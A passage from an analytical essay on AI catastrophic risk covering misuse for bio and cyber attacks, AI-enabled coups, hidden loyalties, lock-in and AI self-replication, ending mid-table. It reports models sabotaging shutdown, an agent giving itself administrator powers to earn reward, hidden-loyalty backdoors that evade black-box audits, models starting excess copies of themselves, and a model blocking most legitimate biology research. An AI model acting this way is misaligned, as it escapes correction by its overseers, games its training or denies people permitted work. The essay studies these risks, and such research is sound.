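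Another exercise suggests that AI may do more to help experts work in neighbouring fields than to turn novices into experts. Anthropic and a partner gave five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant-disease specialists. Their plans scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others, and the best team without a plant-disease specialist beat one of the teams with one on every measure. If the same applies to weapons, AI could let a trained microbiologist do work that used to require someone from a neighbouring field. More people would then be capable of that work, but far fewer than if AI gave the skill to the general public.

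The judgement that models remain below CB-2 is less certain than it sounds. When Anthropic assessed the earlier Mythos 5, it called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The threshold also changed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to cross.

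In its independent review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR notes that the decision depended on tests with human participants. Small panels of experts can disagree widely. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero.

If a model can help novices at all, the filters that keep the public from getting that help matter a lot. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an 11-month lapse. The chats involved contractors rather than ordinary customers, so the lapse is better evidence that safeguards can fail unnoticed than that attackers gained anything. An open-weight model with the same abilities would be a bigger problem because users can remove its safeguards.

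### Skill in computer attacks

The evidence that AI supplies skill is much stronger in computer security, where an attacker needs no laboratory and can find out within seconds whether something worked. Fortune (2025) reported in November on an espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected in September. Anthropic blamed the campaign with "high confidence" on a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had manipulated Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, into trying to break into about 30 targets around the world. Anthropic stressed that the AI had carried out attacks itself as well as giving advice.

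That case alone does little to support the many-attackers argument, since a powerful state already has skilled hackers. The more important evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that the method had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. A political activist, several criminals and a state spy each sustained campaigns against multiple victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

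Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how well they organise AI systems to do the work, and no longer in technical skill.

Anthropic can see only what happens on its own services, and it chose the most notable cases for its September report. It also has a commercial interest in appearing both powerful and vigilant. None of the cyber cases involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The safeguards on those models may be working, but weaker models were enough for the misuse in these cases.

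OpenAI's ratings provide similar evidence. In September 2026, it gave the model GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The rating describes what the model could do and doesn't measure how many criminals have gained the skill.

Computer attacks already happen every day, so the formula for the chance of at least one attack is not much use here. The concern is how many more there will be and how bad the worst will get. The attacks Anthropic describes are mainly espionage, theft and extortion, which can ruin a company without threatening civilisation. Attacks on power or water supplies could kill people, and so could malicious software that copies itself beyond its maker's control.

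### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a test on 1,829 already published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results.

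This is good news for Firefox users, but a defender's success can be temporary, because software in which one model finds no flaws may contain many that the next model can find. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The side with the best model therefore has an advantage, and Anthropic tries to give defenders that advantage by limiting the least restricted version to vetted users. That works as long as criminals can't get a comparable model elsewhere.

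A head start also helps only the defenders who can use it. If defenders get a model six months before attackers do, a browser company can send security fixes to most of its users within days. A hospital running old equipment that no supplier still updates may be no safer after six months.

Attackers can also adapt quickly. One operator in Anthropic's September report, whom the company links to Russian espionage, had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted the burden back onto defenders. It seems too early to say which side gains overall. Well-run organisations may become safer while badly run ones become much less safe, and an average would not show this difference.

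Biology looks less favourable to defenders. They have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, then distribute it to billions of people, while an attacker might need to release a contagious germ only once. But the attacker also has to obtain physical materials and equipment, which gives defenders chances to intervene. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people don't own the machines themselves. Measures like these can work even if an AI has already explained everything to the attacker.

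### Resilience and restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society should rely mainly on such later defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for *resilience*, which means making harm harder to carry out and easier to recover from, over restricting who can have powerful models. They expect restrictions to become harder to enforce as more people learn to build such models, and they worry that a society which depends on restriction will be unprepared when it fails. They also point out that a model usually lacks the context to recognise misuse. A persuasive email could be an advertisement or part of a fraud, and an email filter can judge better because it can see who sent the email and to how many people.

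Events in 2026 show how hard it is to judge biological research without context. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described five cases of biological research using Claude that could have helped weapons development. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, notes that the company couldn't tell whether the purpose was legitimate, since research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen. Anthropic shut the work down anyway. If the scientists were honest, this stopped useful research and prevented no harm. Claude Fable 5.2, the general version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, so it also hinders many honest scientists, though less severely.

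A ban can also come too late. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. The group still had to make a weapon that worked in the physical world, and its test of a guided rocket appears to have failed.

Resilience works best when failures are frequent and small enough to learn from, as with email fraud and most computer attacks. Waiting to learn from the first failure is a poor plan when that failure could be a pandemic that kills millions. Restricting the most dangerous help with biology from AI therefore seems reasonable even though some people will get around the restriction, because each month of delay gives people more time to build defences. The argument for restricting cyber skills is weaker, since defenders need the same skills to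 repair their systems. Restriction also has a political drawback, because it leaves fewer people with access to the strongest systems.

### Catastrophic or existential

Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or cuts the world economy by more than half for over a decade. He defines a separate version of his hypothesis for existential catastrophe. Someone could accept the many-attackers argument for devastation but reject it for existential catastrophe.

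Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. A disease that killed 90% of people would leave about 800 million, more than were alive in 1700. To kill everybody, it would have to reach remote islands and people who had isolated themselves, and no group could be immune. No known disease has come close, so an attacker would probably need a new one, perhaps several at once. That requires CB-2 abilities, while the argument about large numbers of attackers relies on CB-1, where novices get help with weapons that already exist. The attacks that more people could carry out therefore seem less likely to end humanity. This could change if AI could design new weapons and guide beginners through making them.

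A collapse could also be permanent without killing everyone. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, as in Bostrom's story, recovery might fail because people would remember the recipe and could destroy each new civilisation as it developed. This argument is less convincing for skills that depend on AI. A society without working chips or power stations would have lost the attackers' AI too, and it might have better defences by the time it could build another. So this form of misuse looks much more likely to cause a disaster that humanity recovers from than an existential one.

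The response to such a disaster could last longer than the disaster itself. Bostrom thinks that general protection against mass destruction by individuals would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. After a few attacks that killed millions, many voters might accept that surveillance, which could lead to what Bengio worries about, authoritarian governments that watch everyone.

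## Misuse when a few people control the strongest systems

In the top-down form of misuse, the people to worry about already run something, such as a government, an army or an AI company. They use their AI systems to take control of everyone else and then to keep it. The case for putting this first runs as follows:

1. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate with them.
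2. AI can replace that cooperation.
3. Only a few companies and states have the strongest systems.
4. Somebody with access to those systems will want to seize power or hold on to it.
5. Such rule could last, because AI can also police it.

Without the last premise, the result would be a terrible dictatorship of a kind that people have outlived before.

Bill Hibbard wrote in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AI is more likely to threaten people by helping a small group gain power over the rest than by turning against humanity, as it does in films. He thought an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take over the government. The owners' good intentions didn't reassure him much, because the robots would still be capable of a coup.

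### Why rulers need other people

In August 1991, a group that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters formally commanded nearly every armed person in the country, but too few were willing to fire. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, elite units refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days.

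A plot also has to stay secret. Suppose it needs *n* people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or talking. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^n, which is 77% for five people, 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100. If AI agents did the work of 95 of the 100 people, the chance that nobody refuses or talks would rise from 0.6% to 77%, provided the agents obeyed.

Soldiers refuse orders one at a time and for their own reasons, while copies of one model tend to behave alike. If ordered to fire on a parliament, the copies will probably all obey or all refuse, depending on whether the developer trained them to obey any order or never to fire on one. If they all refuse, the country would be safer than with nervous conscripts. So AI removes the need for other people's cooperation only if the person who wants power can also decide what the AI refuses.

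Workers, like soldiers, can limit a ruler's power, but a general strike can bring down a government only if the strikers' work is needed. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores what it calls a tail risk, in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A ruler whose machines produced most of the country's income could ignore a strike, and would lose little by ignoring taxpayers too.

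### Three routes to a coup

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. The report argues that AI more broadly capable than humans could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and it describes three ways this could happen.

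One way is to make AI openly loyal to a single leader. An army adopts AI for ordinary reasons, such as speed and cost, and somebody has to decide whose orders it follows. A head of state insists that it follow his, even illegal ones. For this to work, the AI must be able to do the jobs of soldiers and officials, he must have the authority to set its loyalties, and parliament, the courts and the generals must fail to stop him. He doesn't need to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out of the way. The drawback for the leader is that much of this happens in public, so people can object while they still hold the jobs he wants to automate.

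*Hidden loyalties* avoid that problem. A system with a hidden loyalty behaves normally in tests but secretly serves one person or group when an opportunity comes. The plotter needs no public office, but he must influence how the developer trains the system without honest colleagues noticing, and other people must then put the system somewhere important, such as an army. Davidson and colleagues expect this to become easier as AI does more of the work of building AI, because fewer engineers would see what was going on. A disloyal system could also pass its loyalty on to the successors it helped to build.

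*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an early test of this idea. Researchers gave models of three sizes a narrow hidden loyalty, then tried to detect it with *black-box* methods, which examine a model's behaviour but not its internal workings. The auditors did better once they knew whom the model served, but detection remained low. Checking the training data, by contrast, reliably found the planted examples. An army that buys a finished system therefore can't depend on testing it from outside, and somebody independent has to inspect how the developer made it. The experiment shows that a simple loyalty is hard to find, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could carry out a coup.

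The remaining route is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government use abilities that nobody else has in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking to gain power until they can take over. This requires a real lead over everyone else and a way to keep others from gaining the same access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how companies use their most advanced systems internally, warns that these companies may acquire capabilities usually associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without democratic checks.

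The same report describes a seizure of power that nobody intends. A government comes to depend on one company's AI for critical operations, until it can no longer refuse the company anything. This is hard to call misuse at first, since nobody has asked the AI to do harm, but it becomes misuse once the company's owners notice the government's dependence and exploit it.

### Who has the strongest systems

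Developers already withhold some of their most capable systems from the public, as Anthropic does with the least restricted version of Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, has been using Mythos. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior NSA officials argued they needed the model to repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, and current and former officials described tests of whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks. There are sensible reasons for all of this, but it gives an intelligence agency abilities that most citizens, companies and foreign governments can't use.

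A state can also decide who else gets a model. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the US Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. The department lifted them 18 days later.

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that the strongest systems will stay with a few owners. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that these models were about three months behind the best ones on average. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. On either estimate, a would-be dictator who relied on having a better model than everyone else would have to act quickly.

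These figures probably understate the lead a plotter inside a company would have, though. They compare models that outsiders can test, while the plotter might have a model that outsiders haven't seen. If the company keeps it for six months before release, a four-month gap becomes ten months. The lead would also matter more if AI greatly sped up research. At ten times the current pace, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months do now.

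Having the weights is not enough either, because running millions of copies takes an enormous number of chips. A government that can run a million copies of a model is much stronger than opponents who can run only a thousand copies of it. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their data on large AI machines, and China about 15%. Companies' share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's machines, so the exact shares are uncertain.

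So the third premise holds up fairly well, though "a few" still means several rival companies and at least two states. Their rivalry might protect everyone else, depending on who sets the limits on what AI will do.

### The dispute over what an AI may refuse

That question reached the courts in 2026. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department in 2025. When the department sought wider use of Claude, Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models too unreliable for them, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it opposed. The department wanted access for every lawful purpose, and the talks failed. On 27 February, as Harris and Cho report, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the department formally designated the company a supply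 chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

The department had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the government had presented evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to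 cooperate during an operation, even without hostile intent from Anthropic.

The judges also considered Anthropic's continuing influence over the model. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The same reasoning would apply to almost any developer. It resembles the worry about hidden loyalties, since a buyer can't easily tell whose wishes the maker has built in.

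In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a television interview on 20 November that the company was still a risk because its terms rule out uses such as weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

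Other companies have reached agreements. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that Google's agreement allows any lawful use but excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Several Google DeepMind employees resigned over the company's military work. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said Google's oversight was too weak for classified settings. OpenAI says its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

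One document suggests that the Pentagon would have preferred a model that rarely refused requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that asked for "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the document was an earlier draft and that the company rejected the wording. Biddle had requested only final documents, and nothing he received was marked as a draft, so it isn't clear whether this was the signed version.

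None of this amounts to a coup, and the department has a respectable argument. Troops need equipment that works, and many people would be uneasy if a private company could veto an elected government's operations. Such a veto would also put great power in a few hands. But the 1991 Soviet coup failed because people refused orders, and a model that almost never refuses would be more useful to dishonest generals as well as honest ones. Restricting the model to "lawful" purposes helps only while someone other than the user decides what is lawful.

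Company rules look like a weak substitute. The Pentagon went on using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had failed, and the NSA kept Mythos despite the ban, so the government still needed the technology despite its anger. When Anthropic held out, the Pentagon also had other suppliers, and by May it had agreements for classified systems with xAI, Google and six other technology companies. Competition between developers, which is supposed to prevent any of them from becoming too powerful, made it easier here for the Pentagon to do without the company that refused.

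It might be better for legislatures to write a short list of things that no government AI may do for anyone, such as help cancel an election. The list would not affect ordinary military tasks, and neither the company nor the ministry would choose the limits alone. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

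### Greed and the will to rule

Most selfish people don't want to be dictators. A greedy factory owner wants customers who can afford his goods and courts that enforce his contracts, and he can get richer while his neighbours do too. Someone who wants to rule has to take power from others, because two people can't both have the final say. So evidence that AI companies chase profit is, by itself, weak support for the fourth premise.

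The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of them successful. Few took place in rich, long-established democracies, where the difficulty of finding helpers may have deterred plotters. If AI removes that difficulty, these countries' record becomes less reassuring.

There are far fewer possible plotters than possible terrorists, but each is much better placed. Suppose that 30 people have enough control over the strongest systems to attempt a takeover, and that each has an independent 1% chance of trying within ten years. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. These numbers are invented, and an attempt could fail, but people who compete for the top job in a state or a large company probably want power more than most people do. A leader with no wish to rule the world might also seize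 power out of fear that a rival he considers worse would do so first.

Selfish people want a prosperous world too, which is a good reason to expect that greedy people won't knowingly wreck the economy, but it is less reassuring about rulers. The Kim family has stayed in charge of North Korea for decades while keeping it poor, perhaps because a more open economy would threaten its control. And if machines produced nearly everything, a ruler could live in luxury without needing anyone else to be productive or well paid.

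The same abundance might make him generous, though. If output were a hundred times today's, 1% of it would match everything the world now produces, and a secure ruler might give that away to be loved. People could then be comfortable but have no say in anything important. This would be a catastrophe to somebody who thinks self-government and the freedom to correct moral mistakes are a large part of humanity's prospects, but perhaps not to somebody who cares mainly about material welfare.

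### Whether such rule could last

Past tyrannies ended when the ruler died, lost a war or faced a revolt, or when his successors lost faith in the system. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treats succession as a major weakness of totalitarian states, since the Soviet Union and China both relaxed after Stalin and Mao died. He also thinks that freer and richer countries undermine totalitarian ones by their example, so he worries most about a world government. He guesses there's a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25% if it falls to one.

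Nobody should take the exact figures seriously, but the 250-fold difference shows how much of Caplan's worry depends on the loss of outside rivals.

AI could make a tyrant less dependent on other people. Surveillance has required many staff and informants. East Germany's secret police had roughly 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants for a population of about 16 million. Bales notes that facial recognition lets governments use video surveillance on a previously impossible scale, and that states could use such tools to identify protesters. Human watchers may also become disloyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones, and that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders manage with a much smaller coalition. It adds that better surveillance could catch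 bioterrorists and people plotting coups.

Succession is harder, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a solution in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). *Lock-in* means that a set of values or institutions becomes fixed for an extremely long time. Human successors interpret the founder's wishes and gradually change them. An AI could store a detailed record of those wishes, keep copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. It could also check each new generation of AI against the record before handing over control. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution run this way, and backed by most of the world's economic and military power, could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years.

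A regime could last longer than any before it without being invulnerable. If it has a 2% chance of falling each year, it has only a 13% chance of surviving a century. If AI cuts that yearly chance to 0.1%, the regime has a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. To last a million years, it would need a yearly chance of falling of around one in a million or less, and it would have to keep the chance that low through changes nobody can now foresee.

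There are other reasons for doubt. A dictator can count on his AI only if somebody has solved the alignment problem. If training has left the AI with slightly different aims from his, it could take power itself, and frightened advisers are unlikely to warn him. He also has to want his present opinions enforced forever, while many people, including some dictators, would like to be able to change their minds. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the lock-in mechanisms that people are fairly likely to develop within our lifetimes, but he says he isn't very confident that such events will occur.

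Geography affects how bad the result would be. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, but Grey and Segerie think that humanity could recover from authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people. An AI-backed tyranny in one country looks much more likely than one that covers the world, and free countries elsewhere might eventually help to end it. (Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI one is a separate question.)

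### Rival powers and slow institutions

History gives some reason to hope that rivals would prevent a world dictatorship. Bales, who assumes in his scenario that no single actor will dominate, points out that the world has always had several centres of power. Even after the Cold War, other countries remained strong enough to check the United States. An AI takeover of the whole world would be the first exception to this pattern, and would probably have to overcome opponents with nuclear weapons.

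But rivals do much less to protect people inside a country. Foreign powers didn't stop Stalin from ruling the Soviet Union. Two AI-backed dictatorships could hold each other back indefinitely, but neither would have any reason to free the other's citizens, and each could cite the other to justify keeping its emergency powers. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one company's hidden loyalty couldn't control all of them. That is a sensible precaution against a disloyal supplier, but it won't help if the plotter heads the government doing the buying.

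Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because institutions take decades to reorganise around a new technology. The Pentagon, for example, still uses aircraft designed in the 1950s. A government that needs years to replace its payroll software will not replace its officers and judges with AI in a single year, so people would have time to respond through elections, lawsuits and strikes.

Slow adoption of AI protects against some ways of seizing power better than others. Replacing a whole civil service would take many years. A coup that needed only a few automated battalions, or a few officials with exclusive access to a powerful model, could happen while most of the government still worked as it does now. Armies also have a reason to hurry. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone company Draganfly, told Dennis that the United States has settled on having people supervise military AI from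 outside the system because its adversaries' AI makes decisions so quickly. Chell, who sells such systems, says that a human still makes the final decision to fire. If armies automate that decision too in order to keep up, there will be no soldier who could refuse to fire, even if nobody planned a coup.

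## Whether a self-directed AGI would want to reproduce

In both forms of misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim, whereas the reproducing AGI has an aim of its own, which includes making more copies of itself. People who argue about whether an AGI would "want to copy itself" often mean different things by the phrase. Suppose a national archive gives an AGI ten million old letters to translate by Friday.

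Suppose an archive uses an AGI to translate documents by Friday. The AGI may be *able* to copy itself, because it can reach its own weights and start them on another machine, but ability alone doesn't make copying likely. If the archive *instructs* it to run 50 copies, it copies itself because it does what people ask. If nobody mentions copies but the AGI starts 50 because one can't finish by Friday, copying is an *instrumental goal*, something it pursues because it helps with another goal. If the AGI is still renting servers on Saturday for new copies that have nothing to translate, copying has become an *end in itself*.

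How to stop an AGI from copying itself depends on why it does so. If it was instructed to make copies, a new instruction will stop it. If it makes copies to meet a deadline, it will stop when they use more resources than they contribute, so a later deadline might be enough. If it values copies for their own sake, neither a new instruction nor a later deadline will stop it.

An AGI could have a reproductive drive without valuing copies for their own sake. If it found a reason to copy itself in almost every job, it would behave much like an AGI that did value them. The tendency has to be stable, though, so copying itself often during one busy week wouldn't be enough.

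### Why almost any goal might favour copying

The usual argument for expecting such a drive has four premises:

1. The AGI has lasting goals.
2. More copies would help with most such goals.
3. The AGI realises this.
4. Nothing restrains it, such as its other values or the risk of getting caught.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued early on, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), that even a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself unless its designers are very careful. The robot can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it play better, so it needs no malice to do these things.

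Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He thought a highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal, but that a few intermediate aims would help with nearly all of them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. The idea that different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims is called *instrumental convergence*.

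Copying itself would serve several of the aims on Bostrom's list. A backup protects against accidents, and copies on more machines can do more work. Bengio adds in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI could pool the experience of all its copies and so learn faster than people can. Bostrom also points out that software that can copy itself has less reason to protect any particular copy. An AGI with a thousand copies elsewhere might not resist when someone switches one off, so accepting shutdown doesn't prove that an AI is harmless.

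Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that, in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open. Suppose switching an AI off leads to one outcome, while an AI that stays on can reach any of three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the switched-off outcome comes first in a quarter of them, so staying on is best for three quarters of the possible goals. If staying on could lead to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best for 99% of the possible goals.

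The proof assumes an AI that sees its whole situation and chooses perfectly, in an environment where the outcomes it could reach are similar enough to swap with the ones it gives up. "Most goals" means most ways of shuffling rewards among the outcomes, which isn't how training produces goals. The theorems also aren't specifically about copying. Applying them to copying requires showing that it keeps more outcomes within reach, but it could leave fewer if a company dismantles any AI it catches copying itself.

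The risk of getting caught matters even to an AI without scruples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it stays where it is. A secret copy would raise the chance to 99%, but if people discover the copy they will shut everything down, and the chance will fall to zero. If *d* is the probability of discovery, copying helps only if:

(1 − d) × 99% > 90%

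So *d* has to be below about 9%. But if the operators plan to replace the AI, and staying put leaves it only a 20% chance, copying helps whenever *d* is below about 80%. An AGI might therefore run on one machine for years without trying to escape, then try in the week someone schedules its replacement, even though its goals haven't changed. This is a good reason to include threats of termination in tests.

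### Reasons an AGI might not copy itself

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines instrumental convergence by asking which choices would be rational for an AI whose desires were picked at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's present desires and give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument supports fears of catastrophe only weakly. The argument is hard to apply to copying because an AI with random desires about the world could dislike a world full of its copies as easily as it could like one.

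However, nobody builds AIs with random goals. Companies want systems that finish long, hard jobs, and extra copies help with many of those. They also want systems that stay within budget and stop when told, which gives a system reasons not to copy itself. Averaging over all possible goals can't show which of these tendencies training will strengthen more.

Another objection is that only evolved creatures have an urge to survive and multiply. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. The two go together in humans because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argue that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve.

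An AGI would not have evolved, which is a good reason to doubt that it would value copies for their own sake unless somebody designed or trained it to. But it could still copy itself as a means to another goal, without any instinct to reproduce. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so an order to fetch coffee gives it a reason to stay on. LeCun thinks engineers can build in limits that outweigh such reasons. Perhaps they can, but that depends on how good the engineering is, and the absence of evolution doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

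An AI also can't be sure that its copies will share its goals. An exact copy starts with the same weights but soon has different experiences, and perhaps different instructions. A copy that also wants the letters translated is an ally, but if the AGI wants the highest score for itself, a copy with the same goal is an equally capable rival. Improved versions are riskier, because the AGI would have to solve the alignment problem that its own makers faced. These risks are a reason for an AGI to prefer exact copies and keep in touch with them, but they seem a much weaker reason to make none at all.

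### How copying could become an end in itself

Someone could build an AI whose main goal is to survive and reproduce, which Bengio calls the most dangerous case. He thinks the fastest route to a *rogue AI*, one that could act in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity, is for a skilled person to build it on purpose, perhaps out of hatred or during a psychotic episode. That begins as misuse, since the maker chose the AI's goal, but the AI could keep copying itself after its maker had died or changed his mind.

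A designer might give an AGI the same drive out of affection or curiosity. Bengio notes that many researchers like the idea of building human-like entities with emotions, and he warns against giving them a survival instinct. Evolution gave every animal this instinct, but the harm was limited because no single animal had the massive destructive power that a superintelligent AI might have.

Bengio also describes *wireheading*, in which an AI learns to control its own reward directly. The AI could then care more about keeping the reward coming than about anything people had asked for. It would have a strong reason to protect itself and perhaps to make backups, though copying would still be a means to the reward. Bengio compares misaligned AIs to companies for which survival becomes so important that they pollute and pay the fine. The comparison is suggestive, but companies are made up of people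 who already want to keep their jobs.

A desire to reproduce could also come from human writing. Language models learn from text by people who fear death and want children, and from stories about computers that escape. A model might act out such a story when its situation resembles one. But if rewording the prompt makes the behaviour disappear, it isn't a stable tendency.

Training can also turn a useful trick into a habit. OpenAI describes an agent whose task required a social-media post to show a particular time. The agent had no proper way to set the time, so it gave itself administrator powers and changed it. It received a reward, which could make similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this sort of probing increased during one of the training runs behind a research model that later helped attack another company. If starting extra copies often earned a reward, training might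 strengthen copying in the same way, until a model copied itself even when doing so no longer helped. Selection could have a similar effect without a trainer, because systems that tend to copy themselves would eventually outnumber the others.

### Experiments on what models are inclined to do

In the best-known experiments on shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that the computer would shut down before they finished, which they could prevent by tampering with the shutdown program. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the work to models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, and reports sabotage in up to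 97% of runs.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with an instruction that clearly put the shutdown ahead of the maths problems, the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests at least some of them had been trying to finish the problems and had misjudged which instruction mattered more. The models weren't asked to copy themselves in these experiments either, so the results are evidence about one possible motive for copying, not about copying itself.

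Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested something closer to it. They gave 21 models two jobs in a simulated data centre, with ten trials of each job. Each model ran as a service on a group of computers and could start more instances of itself with ordinary management tools.

In the first job, too many requests overloaded the service, and the model's instructions were to "take appropriate measures" until the load was healthy again. In the second, the model's primary mission was to keep its service continuously available, and the prompt included a warning that the system might remove instances to save resources. Neither prompt mentioned copies. The table shows how many of the ten trials ended with any copies, and how many ended with more copies than the job required.

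| Model | Overload: any copies | Overload: too many | Removal: any copies | Removal: too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
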